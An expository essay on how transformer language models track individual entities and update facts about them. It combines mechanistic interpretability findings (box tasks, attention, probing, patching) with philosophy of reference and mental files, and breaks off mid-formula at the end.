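# How Language Models Represent Individual Entities and Update Facts About Them

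## How a transformer handles entities and facts

Entity tracking means matching the facts in a text to the right person, place or thing, and updating those facts as the text goes on. Human readers do this without noticing. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do it too. Whatever method they use developed during training, since engineers didn't build a component for it.

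Suppose a text reads, "Ann lives in Leeds. Bob lives in Leeds. Ann has moved to York." A careful reader now knows that Ann lives in York and Bob still lives in Leeds, although the first two sentences described both in the same words. The reader can also infer that Ann and Bob no longer live in the same city, and that the river through Ann's city is now the Ouse instead of the Aire. Many other facts about Ann, such as her age and who her brother is, stay the same. If she had a job in Leeds, the reader can't tell whether she has kept it.

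Ann, Bob, Leeds and York are entities, or individuals, which are particular people and places as opposed to kinds such as "doctor" or "city". Where Ann lives is one of her attributes, and binding is the pairing of that attribute with Ann so that it does not get mixed up with Bob's. An address book has one entry per person, which the owner corrects when the person moves and consults for every question about them. An individual slot would be an entry of that sort inside a model. Which properties of a slot do transformer language models have? Does consistent updating depend on those properties?

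### The box task

Many researchers measure entity tracking with more artificial texts than the one about Ann. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, described some boxes and their contents in plain English, followed the description with a series of changes, and tested whether a model could infer the final contents. A short text in this style might read, "The coin is in Box 0, the shell is in Box 1, the rope and the candle are in Box 2. Put the stamp into Box 1. Remove the candle from Box 2. Move the coin from Box 0 to Box 1." The model must then complete "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the shell, the stamp and the coin. A text can also swap the contents of two boxes. Ann has only one home at a time, but a box can hold several things, so putting an object in adds to the contents without replacing them.

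The standard version has seven boxes and between one and twelve operations. Many of its questions are easy because no operation touched the box in question, so the model only has to copy from the opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore sorts its results by the number of operations that affected the box. Llama 7B, a small open model from 2023, got 98 per cent of the untouched boxes right and 4 per cent of the others. A single average of 29 per cent would have hidden this difference.

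A model can also get the answer from the wording. In the original task, the description has the form "Box 1 contains the apple", so a model can find the earlier copy of "Box 1 contains the" and repeat the next word. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sentences ("the apple is in Box 1") to block that shortcut. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) uses a version closer to ordinary prose, in which a character called Emma tidies her room and moves wallets, keys and postcards between bags and drawers.

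### Tokens and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are based on the transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a whole answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

Inside, the model starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and refines it layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

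$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and $f_i^{l}$ is the contribution of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network). Each layer takes the running vector as input and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for much more than the word's identity. The vector at "Leeds" may hold, in separate directions, that the word names a city, that it came early in the text, and that it is linked to Ann. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

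### Attention moves information, MLPs supply it

Attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. From the vectors in the residual stream, a head computes three smaller vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at token $t$ with the key at each token $t'$ that it can read, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

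$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result into the stream at $t$. When the text ends with a question about where Ann lives, a head at the last token can issue a query that matches keys marked "goes with Ann" and bring back the value "York". As Elhage and colleagues stress, the matching and the copying are separable. The features that make a token easy to find need not be the features that the head copies from it, and that separation is what makes it possible to look up a city by a person's name.

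The copying shortcut in the box task uses two attention heads in sequence. If the text runs A B C A B, a head in an early layer writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position that follows the earlier B, which holds C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. Researchers call this later head an induction head. It can predict the contents of an untouched box correctly without representing boxes or objects.

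An MLP, by contrast, works on one token's vector at a time:

$$f = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. One can read the formula as a memory. Each row of $W_1$ is a pattern, and when the incoming vector $h$ fits it, the MLP adds the corresponding column of $W_2$ to the residual stream. On this reading, an MLP that receives the vector for "York" might add the information that York stands on the Ouse. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues and report later experiments that found factual associations in these layers. They also warn that transformers tend to store and process information redundantly, so a component with a strong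 effect on a model's recall of a fact may be only a small part of what produces that recall.

### A token sees only earlier tokens

Language models of this kind also use causal masking, so an attention head at a given token can use information only from that token and the ones before it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the residual stream is the only channel between the parts of the network. Since the MLPs process each token separately, information from later tokens cannot reach earlier ones.

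The vectors at "Leeds" in the first sentence depend only on "Ann lives in Leeds", so they are the same whether or not the text goes on to describe her move. The sentence about York cannot remove the old pairing the way one would cross out an old entry in an address book. The pairing remains unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to it.

The rule also limits where a pairing can be stored. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in "Tim loves tea" the network cannot copy "tea" back into the stream at "Tim". Similarly, the first mention of Ann cannot hold any information from "Leeds", and the earliest token that can hold both is "Leeds". The second mention of Ann, at the start of the sentence about her move, can draw on "Leeds" but not "York". Only tokens from "York" onwards can draw on both cities. A text about Ann therefore produces a series of vectors,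 each computed from what the model had read up to that point, and the architecture alone does not make any one of them the record of Ann.

The model therefore has to update a fact without erasing the old value. Later tokens might carry a new record that receives more attention than the old one, or a mark that the old value is out of date. Or the model might do nothing special at the time of the move and separate old from new only when a question arrives. A model that writes out its reasoning can also state the update in a sentence such as "Ann is now in York", which later tokens can attend to directly. Causal masking allows all of these, and experiments are needed to tell which of them a trained model uses.

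### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

When a text says where Ann lives, a model holds that fact in its activations, the temporary vectors it computes while reading. These don't carry over to another text about another Ann, and a new sentence in the same text can change the fact. If a model has learned that York stands on the Ouse, it stores that fact in its weights, the numbers in matrices such as $W_1$ and $W_2$ that are set during training and stay the same for every text. The model can retrieve the fact at any token where the context prompts it, and causal masking doesn't affect this. Changing the fact requires changing the weights, by further training or by a direct edit.

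A model's activations and weights can hold different facts about the same entity. If a story moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model reading it has Rome in its activations and Paris in its weights. Reading the story does not change the weights. If an engineer edits the weights to place the tower in Rome, the answer changes for every text, including texts unrelated to the story.

Many questions require information from both the text and the weights. To name the river in Ann's city, a model has to retrieve York from the text and then the Ouse from the weights. If it answers "the Aire", it may have retrieved Ann's old city and then the correct river for that city. The error would then be in updating her city, but checking only the river would make it look like an error in recalling the river.

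### Probes, interchange interventions and ablation

Researchers can seldom tell from a model's answers alone how it reached them, so they also study its activations, using three main tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. To test whether the vector at the last token of a text encodes Ann's current city, one would run the model on a few thousand texts about people who move, record the vector at that token in each, and train the classifier to predict the city. If it succeeds on new texts, the vector contains that information. Tang and colleagues trained a hundred such probes for the box task, one for each object that could occur. Each probe has eight possible outputs, the seven boxes and "nowhere". In the coin and candle example, the coin's probe should output "Box 1" and the candle's probe should output "nowhere".

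A probe can score high accuracy while detecting little, because most objects are absent from most boxes and a probe that always predicts "absent" is usually right. In one of their tests on CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in a given box were right 88 per cent of the time about objects the text had mentioned. But they detected only 29 per cent of the objects that were in a box, and only 13 per cent of their "present" predictions were correct. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a model may not use the information a probe detects, and that a probe may miss information encoded in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

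Interchange interventions, also known as activation patching, test whether a model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, takes an activation from one run, and puts it in the same place in the other. Suppose Ann stays in Leeds in the first text and moves to York in the second, and the model gives the answer "York" a probability of 0.1 in the first run and 0.9 in the second. If putting one vector from the second run into the first raises the probability to 0.7, that vector carries something that affects the answer, and the transplant has recovered (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or three quarters, of the difference.

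Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested what the vector at the last token carries by using two texts chosen so that each possibility would produce a different answer. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Ann comes second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about her. They moved the vector from the second run into the first. If the vector records "the second person", the answer should become "jam"; if it records "Ann", "ale"; and if it points to the word "pie", "pie". But "pie" was also the answer in the second run, so the vector may have carried the finished answer rather than the information the model uses to find it. They needed a further experiment to distinguish these two explanations.

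Patching is also a poor fit for studying removals. Tang and colleagues note that when a text takes an object out of a box, the model succeeds by leaving a word out of its answer, and patching was not designed to detect a missing word. A matched text is also often hard to write, because an object can only be removed from a box that already contains it.

In an ablation, the experimenter replaces the output of a component, such as one attention head, with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measures how the model's performance changes. If a model locates Ann correctly in 90 texts out of 100, but in only 45 after a certain head is ablated, removing the head halves the model's accuracy. Ablation can also impair the model generally, so a proper test compares this loss with the loss from ablating randomly chosen heads and checks that the model can still do unrelated tasks. A small loss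 does not show that the head is unimportant in normal operation, because other components may do the same job or take it over once the head is removed.

A more targeted ablation erases only the information a probe has found and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Tang and colleagues did this in CodeLlama-13B for sentences such as "Remove the candle from Box 2". Their probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing this information at the object's name made the model include the object in its answers again, while erasing it at the box number did not change the answers.

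## What it is to represent an individual

To correct Ann's address, a reader must be able to think about Ann in particular. Suppose the reader thinks of her only as "the woman in Leeds with a brother". Once Ann moves to York, that description fits somebody else or nobody, so the reader can no longer use it to pick her out. An update has to change the information about Ann while keeping track of who it is about.

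Descriptivism is the view that names and thoughts pick out particular things by description. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* sets out the version that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous by attacking it. In this version, competent speakers associate each name with a description, and the name refers to whatever fits that description, or fits it best. John Searle proposed a looser version, in which a name refers to the thing that has most of a set of properties. Searle's version can handle Ann's move to another city, because she keeps most of her properties, but two other cases are harder for it.

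### Two spheres and a false biography

In 1952 Max Black imagined a universe that contains only two iron spheres, exactly alike and each a mile across. He used the case to challenge the principle that no two things can share all their properties. Any description that fits one sphere also fits the other, including "is some distance from another iron sphere". So we can say that there are two spheres, but we can't single out one of them by description.

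The descriptivist's best reply is that nobody in Black's universe is thinking about either sphere, and a philosopher outside it who says "call one of them Castor" has not yet chosen one. A thinker inside the universe would break the symmetry, because one of the spheres would be on her left. This reply handles the case as Black described it, but it relies on the word "her". If the universe also contained an exact double of the thinker, facing a matching scene, "the sphere on my left" would fit a single sphere only if "my" already referred to her and not the double. Michael Devitt has made the general point that what a description refers to depends on what the words inside it refer to, so some word must connect to the world in a way other than by description.

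Descriptions can single out an individual more easily in a text. If a story introduces two identical spheres, it has to mention one first, and "the first sphere mentioned" fits only that one. A language model has access to the order of the words, so the fact that two characters are exactly alike doesn't by itself stop it from telling them apart.

Kripke's case concerns people about whom most of our beliefs are false. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel took the credit. If "Gödel" meant whoever proved incompleteness, everyone would have been talking about Schmidt. It seems clear that they have been saying false things about Gödel instead. In Koch's variant, Martha, who has been cut off from the news for years, first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy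 theorist, who tells her that he was born outside the United States. This is her only belief about Obama, and it is false of him but true of billions of other people. Yet when she asks who Obama is and whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

Kripke's alternative is that a name refers to a person through a chain of use. Someone gives the person a name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Martha's word refers to Obama because the chain that reached her leads back to him. Kripke adds that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from.

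Descriptivists can reply by putting the chain into the description. Martha believes that Obama is the person her informant called "Barack Obama", and that description fits only him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) points out that the description can't be "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano", since later generations might have given him the name. "The person at the start of the chain through which this name reached me" avoids that problem. Critics answer that small children use names without any notion of such a chain, and that if the chain already determines whom the name refers to, the description adds nothing. The dispute continues, but this reply gives up the idea that Martha's beliefs about Obama's life determine whom she means. Those beliefs could all be wrong, or could change, and the name would still refer to him.

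### Mental files

Many philosophers compare the representation of an individual to a file. *Mental Files* (Goodman, 2024) traces the comparison through five decades of work. In John Perry's 1980 version, a teacher writes a card about each student on the first day of class. One card describes a woman from Ottumwa who has blonde hair, wears a red sweater and sits in the first seat to the left. Later that day the teacher erases her seat from the card and changes "has on a red sweater" to "once wore a red sweater". At the next class she sits somewhere else, but he recognises her from what remains on the card. The teacher opened this file when he first met her, and he can add whatever he comes to believe about her.

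Perry wanted to explain what it is to keep believing something. Suppose you believed on Wednesday that the man near the bar was the dean, and you believe today that the man at the podium is the dean. Even if they are the same man, you may have failed to recognise him and changed your mind about who the dean is. You have kept your belief only if today's entry belongs to the same file as Wednesday's, meaning it developed from the earlier entry as you kept track of one man. Updates work the same way. If the same file contains "lives in Leeds" in May and "lives in York" in June, it represents one person as having moved.

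Files also explain how facts about one person combine. From "Ann lives in Leeds" and "Ann plays the cello", a reader can conclude that someone in Leeds plays the cello, provided both sentences are about the same Ann. At some point, the way the reader stores these facts has to treat them as facts about one person. Adding the belief "the first Ann is the second Ann" would not be enough, because that belief mentions Ann twice more, and connecting those mentions with the earlier ones would take yet another belief, and so on without end. Goodman traces this argument to John Campbell's work. File theorists say the reader treats both facts as being about one person by storing them in one file.

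According to François Recanati, a file is about Ann because of the relation that supplies its information, such as seeing her or hearing about her. The entries don't determine whom the file is about, so a file full of errors is still about Ann, and it remains about her even if its owner replaces every entry. Gareth Evans gave the information a larger role. In Koch's account of his view, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, whether or not that information is true of the source. A name's reference can therefore change. In Evans's example, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until foreign travellers took it for the name of the island, though none of them meant to change its use. By the same reasoning, if a reader kept entering facts about a second Ann in the first Ann's file, the file would eventually be about the second Ann.

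Goodman herself argues that descriptions fix the reference of some files. In a detective's file on an unknown murderer, for example, the entry "committed the murder" determines whom the file is about, and the detective can't remove it as she could remove an entry about the murderer's height.

Two files can merge when a person learns that they are about the same individual. In Peter Strawson's example, someone who has separate cards for Cicero and Tully learns that they were one man, and replaces both cards with a new one that has both names and all the information. If a merger turns out to be a mistake, the person has to split the card and sort the entries by individual, which is hard without knowing where each entry came from. Recanati at first gave every source its own file, so you would have one for what you see of Ann and another for what her friends tell you. That would make the entries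 easy to sort, but people combine what they see with what they hear all the time. Philosophers still disagree about when two pieces of information belong in the same file.

### Discourse referents

In linguistics, the idea began with Lauri Karttunen's *Discourse Referents* (1976), which opens by imagining a device that reads a text and answers questions about it. Karttunen argued that such a device must keep a record of each individual in the text and add to it whatever the text says about that individual. He then asked which phrases start a new record. The phrase "a car" starts one in "Bill has a car", so the text can continue with "It is black", but that continuation makes no sense after "Bill doesn't have a car", where "a car" starts no record.

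Irene Heim made this into a formal theory in her dissertation of 1982. An indefinite phrase such as "a woman" opens a new numbered card, and a definite phrase such as "she" or "the woman" adds to an existing one. After "A woman bought a dog", card 1 has the entries "is a woman" and "bought 2", and card 2 has "is a dog". "It bit her" then adds an entry to both. Nothing has to link card 1 to any actual woman. The file is true if one can match every card with a real individual so that all the entries hold. Suppose $S$ is the set of matchings that fit the file so far. A sentence $\varphi$ that opens no new card reduces it to

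$$S' = \{\, g \in S : g \text{ satisfies } \varphi \,\}$$

and the file is true as long as at least one matching is left.

In Heim's basic system, a sentence can rule out matchings but never bring any back, so "Ann has moved to York" cannot erase "Ann lives in Leeds". The entries need dates, so that Ann's card puts her in Leeds at one time and in York later. Causal masking in a transformer also leaves the old pairing in place, which makes this system a closer comparison than an address book. The system doesn't merge cards either. "The woman was the mayor" keeps both cards and rules out any matching that gives them different people. The system also has no rule for splitting a card, so a reader who has attached "she" to the wrong woman must go back and rebuild the file from that point.

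### Object files

Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs argued in 1992 that human vision keeps temporary files on the things in view. They showed people letters inside boxes, removed the letters, moved the boxes, and then made a letter reappear in one of them. People named the letter faster if it came back in the box where they had first seen it. The design ruled out location as the explanation, so people must have linked the letter to the box itself.

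A viewer opens an object file when something in the scene catches their attention, before they have worked out what it is. The file then records the object's colour, shape and eventually its category. When onlookers shout that it's a bird, then a plane, then Superman, they are changing the entries in one file. The file stays attached to its object mainly through the object's continuous movement in space. If a yellow ball rolls behind a screen and a red cup comes out the other side at the right moment, viewers see one thing that has changed, even when they know there are two objects.

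In that case the visual system has one file for two objects. Ten-month-old infants make a similar mistake when a red ball and a blue ball appear in turn from opposite sides of a screen, and expect only one object behind it. An object that breaks in two creates the opposite problem, because the old file must stay with one piece, apply to both, or be replaced by new files.

### Is a file only a metaphor?

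The three kinds of file differ in how literally one can take them. Heim defined her cards mathematically, and object files explain measurable differences in reaction time. Mental files are more open to the objection that "file" is only a figure of speech. Goodman and Aidan Gray accept the objection and defend "mental filing without mental files". They argue that people sort their thoughts by the individual each thought is about, but don't need containers to do so.

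Treating files as literal containers leads to puzzles. Most philosophers regard the concept of Ann as part of the belief that Ann lives in Leeds, but if the concept is a file that contains the belief, each would have to contain the other. Relations raise another puzzle. If Ann is Bob's neighbour, that fact could go in her file, his, or both. If it goes in both, someone could correct one copy and forget the other. Goodman and Gray point out that these choices should affect how people think, and that philosophers who believe in files have not usually looked for evidence of such effects.

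Besides his cards, Strawson described a map on which each individual is a dot and each fact is a line. A single line between two dots records that Ann is Bob's neighbour, and a line attached only to Ann's dot records that she is tall. Merging two individuals means replacing two dots with one. James Pryor has since developed a similar picture using mathematical graphs. A dot contains no information itself, but all the lines that meet there concern the same individual.

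Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether a language model treats facts as being about the same individual and whether it stores those facts in one place. A model might treat all the facts about Ann as facts about one woman without storing them together. Failing to find a single place that holds them would not show that the model confuses her with Bob.

### Do a model's words refer to anyone?

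Suppose a chatbot writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. It may have said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, or it may have produced marks that only look like a claim. Mandelkern and Linzen compare two cases. In one, ants wandering over sand happen to trace that sentence. In the other, a student called Luke, whose only information about Peano comes from a mistaken article, sends the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, although he could not tell Peano from Gödel, while the ants have said nothing. Luke has no experience of Peano and no true information about his work, so neither can explain why the name refers to Peano when he uses it. But unlike the ants, he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

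Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings of symbols a model is trained on are connected to the world, though a sceptic might deny it. People used those symbols to refer to things, so each has a history that connects it to the world, and a speaker can refer with a word without knowing its history. They are inclined to think that a model belongs to our speech community, as Luke does, but they don't claim to have proved it, because membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They also imagine Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been through a screen of text. They expect most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

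In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that a theory that appeals to history without intentions is not Kripke's, and that history alone is too coarse to fix what a word refers to. For example, the history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than to some other clear liquid that exists only on a distant planet, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used the word for H₂O. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this, since they mean slightly different things by "water" in different experiments.

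Names face a version of the same problem, because Peano's head was also present whenever anyone called him by his name. His presence alone therefore doesn't settle whether the name refers to him or to his head. The account of human reference has this gap as much as the account of models does. People presumably fill it by intending to name a whole person. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have intentions of this sort, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers.

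In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever consider existing theories of reference too closely fitted to human psychology, and try to make them general enough to cover machines. For names, they use Recanati's theory of mental files. If a neural network that scores loan applicants contains something that works as a file on one applicant, Lucie, that file is about her because its data come from her, even if some of the data are wrong. On this approach, unlike Mandelkern and Linzen's, reference depends partly on how the system organises its information.

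Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so he tries to do without intentions. On his reading, the intention Kripke requires keeps new speakers using a name as earlier speakers did, and excludes someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch thinks that someone who has already learned a name needs no new intention each time she uses it, as long as she doesn't decide to use it differently. Only the moment of learning needs a guarantee of continuity. A person's intention provides this guarantee, but in a model the design provides it, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them.

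Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that training connects a model to any chain of use. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, which doesn't depend on what Kant meant. He still thinks a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers, much as the makers of a thermostat built it to display the right temperature. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. A bigger problem for his comparison is that a photocopier also responds only to marks on paper, yet the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this example to argue that a mechanical process can pass on reference if it reliably reproduces words.

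Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference, because it depends on an earlier use by someone with beliefs and intentions. They argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning this way, since the model takes both the words and the patterns that make sentences intelligible from human text. New names are harder to explain. When they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and invent a new name for him, it described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, played a part in the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre, though presumably no training text uses it for him. A model can also write the code for a new picture and name its parts, which did not exist when people wrote the training texts.

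Could the reference come from some other human? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without such ratings also write intelligibly and follow instructions to some extent.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.
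- **The user.** A random generator could have produced the same prompt.
- **The reader.** They find this reply the most promising and credit it to Cappelen and Dever, but it has to explain why the same marks mean nothing when the wind makes them in sand.

They think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if these best explain its behaviour. On this view, the example is evidence that models have both.

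The evidence is anecdotal, and a descriptivist could read the Starlight example differently, because the story supplies a description in ordinary words that Robespierre fits. Kripke also allows a speaker to introduce a name by description. But someone has to introduce it, and Lederman and Mahowald disagree with their opponents about whether a model can.

### Referring to individuals and keeping them apart

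Whether a model's words refer to individuals is a separate question from whether the model distinguishes between those individuals. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that picks single words at random from human texts. They argue that when it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, just as it does on a photocopy. But the program has no record of Shakespeare and nothing that distinguishes him from Marlowe.

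The reverse is common in tests of entity tracking. Box 1 and the Ann who moves to York are both invented, so a model that answers every question about them correctly has kept several individuals apart without referring to anything. To do this, it needs something like Heim's cards, which must be distinct and receive the right entries but need not correspond to anything real. The results of these tests therefore don't depend on whether a model's words refer.

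Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT internally treats names as detailed descriptions, roughly as Searle thought people do. If so, changing enough of what a model has stored about a person should change which person it treats the name as referring to. Researchers can test this prediction experimentally, whatever their views on reference.

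## The argument that consistent updating needs a slot for each individual

In the 1980s, many psychologists began to model the mind as a network of simple connected units, an approach called connectionism. Critics doubted that such a network could keep facts attached to the right individuals. Their objections are the main source of the argument that a model needs a slot for each individual to update facts consistently.

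### Thoughts with parts

In one of the best-known objections, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn asked how a network could represent the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally (*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, 1988). Some connectionists had suggested switching on a set of features: one for John as the one who acts, one for loving, one for Mary as the person acted on, and three more for Bill, hating and Sally. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary switches on the same six features, because the feature for Mary doesn't record whether somebody loves her or hates her. More specific features, such as "the one who loves Mary", would remove the confusion, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences in the language.

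Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that thoughts are built out of parts, as sentences are out of words. The thought that John loves the girl has the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John, in a different arrangement. They used this to explain why anyone who can think one can also think the other, a property they called systematicity. Their paper is about thought in general, but the point also applies to updating. If the same part stands for Ann in "Ann lives in Leeds" and "Ann has moved to York", a single rule can find both facts and compare them.

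### Individuals and kinds

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that networks also have to distinguish individuals from kinds. He considered networks whose inputs are features such as "has four legs" and "has whiskers". Felix and Morris, two cats with the same features, produce the same input whether they appear separately or together. Activating the features more strongly for two cats doesn't help, because strong activation usually represents confidence and could equally mean one cat seen clearly. Giving Felix his own unit doesn't help much either, since something still has to connect that unit to Felix rather than Morris.

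Marcus's best illustration is an experiment by Cristina Sorrentino. She showed three-year-olds a toy bear in a colourful bib and told them, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib, and put the bib on an identical bear in the original spot. When she asked which one was Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear. Marcus gave the same task to a multilayer perceptron, the type of network used in a transformer's MLP layers, and it associated the name more strongly with the second bear. The network had linked the name to Zavy's appearance and location, and after the switch the second bear matched both.

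People keep track of individuals even when they learn about kinds. Someone who lives alone with a three-legged dog sees that dog far more often than any other, but still believes dogs typically have four legs. According to Marcus, this is because people count dogs instead of sightings of dogs.

Marcus proposed that the mind keeps a separate record for each individual. A table would be too rigid, because its columns are fixed and people can start recording a new sort of fact at any time, such as how many Pokémon cards a sister owns. So he suggested storing facts as sentence-like structures that each contain a code for the individual, as in "cat 32 is named Socks" and "cat 32 likes tuna". He wrote that the code must be "something that once fixed cannot be changed", so it can't be the cat's name or a list of its properties, which can change.

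### Marcus on language models

Marcus has since applied this criticism to language models. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, a mid-2025 essay, he argued that they lack world models, by which he means lasting internal records of entities that a system can keep up to date. His example is Mr Thompson, a character in a children's story. He wrote that nobody can open a language model and say "this is where everything that the machine knows about Mr Thompson is stored", or point to the procedure that updates this knowledge. In December, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that he still held that these models lack world models.

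In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus described an AI-written biography that called the American actor Harry Shearer British. He suggested that the model gave Shearer an attribute common among people like him, because words for entertainers often occur near "British". If he is right, a separate record for Shearer should prevent this kind of mistake.

### The argument in four steps

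None of these authors sets out the whole argument about updating in one place, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. An update is consistent only if every question that depends on the changed fact gets the new answer, and no other answer changes.
2. This requires one place that all those questions read.
3. Transformers have no such place.
4. Therefore transformers cannot update facts consistently.

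Step 1 is close to a definition. It allows "unknown" as a new answer, as with Ann's job in Leeds. Whether the argument succeeds depends on steps 2 and 3.

To assess them, we need to know what would count as a slot. These five criteria draw on Marcus, on Fodor and Pylyshyn, and on the work on mental files, but none of these sources gives the list in this form.

- Two individuals with the same attributes stay two, as Felix and Morris should.
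- The representation survives a change of attributes. Zavy is still Zavy without the bib.
- Every name and role leads to it. If a friend changes his name from Samuel to Mark, people who know him can still use what they know about him, and a question about "Bob's sister" should reach the facts about Ann.
- A new value replaces the old one, so that questions about Ann's city get "York" after she moves.
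- Changing one individual leaves the others alone. In Marcus's example, someone who hears that Aunt Esther has won the lottery doesn't conclude that Aunt Elaine has won it too.

### A table row and a log

Must all the questions about Ann read one place? Suppose a text reports five events. A program with a table keeps one row per person and overwrites the city whenever somebody moves:

| Event | Ann's city | Bob's city |
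|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann lives in Leeds | Leeds | unknown |
| 2. Bob lives in Hull | Leeds | Hull |
| 3. Ann moves to York | York | Hull |
| 4. Bob moves to Leeds | York | Leeds |
| 5. Ann moves to Bath | Bath | Leeds |

At the end, the program holds only the values in the last line. A second program keeps a log of the five events and erases nothing. When someone asks where a person lives, it finds the latest event that gives that person's city. Like the first program, it answers "Bath" for Ann and "Leeds" for Bob.

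The two programs agree on texts of any length. Suppose event $i$ gives person $x_i$ the value $v_i$ for attribute $a_i$. After $n$ events, the log's answer for person $x$ and attribute $a$ is

$$\text{read}_n(x,a) = v_k, \qquad k = \max\{\, i \le n : x_i = x \text{ and } a_i = a \,\}$$

A new event changes this answer for one person and one attribute, just as overwriting one cell of the table does. Either program can also use the answer to handle other questions, such as naming the river in Ann's city by looking up her city and then the river there. The log therefore meets the standard in step 1, although it still contains both Leeds and York and has no single entry that is the record of Ann.

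Marcus's own proposal for human memory, like the log, keeps the facts about cat 32 in separate structures. Marcus thought this might be an advantage, because damage to one structure would destroy only one fact. He suggested that a signal could go out to all the structures at once and the matching ones would respond, which he compared to an auction on eBay. An attention head works in a similar way. His scheme does need every fact about an individual to share a fixed code.

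Someone who accepts step 2 could reply that the log and its rule together count as one place, since every question goes through them. That is a reasonable use of the word "place", but it makes step 3 much harder to defend. Showing that a transformer has no such place would then require showing that it has no shared rule for finding Ann's latest city, not just that it has no row for her.

The table has one clear advantage. Once the program has overwritten Leeds, it can't retrieve the old value by mistake. With a log, it has to apply the same rule for choosing an entry every time it answers a question. If a model used the latest entry to name Ann's city but an older one to work out which river runs through that city, its answers would contradict each other. A table can also fail in this way if the program stored the river in a separate cell when Ann lived in Leeds and didn't update that cell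 after she moved.

### Costs and errors

The table program updates its table as each event arrives, so it can answer a question by reading one cell, however long the text was. The log program searches its log only when a question arrives. It reads backwards from event 5 and finds Ann's city in the first event it checks and Bob's in the second, but it might have to read back through a whole novel to find a fact from the opening page.

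An attention head avoids this search by comparing its query with all earlier tokens in parallel, but it has to favour the latest match strongly enough. Suppose $m$ outdated entries match a query equally well and the latest scores higher by $d$. Under the softmax formula, and ignoring everything else in the text, the latest entry gets a share of

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+m}$$

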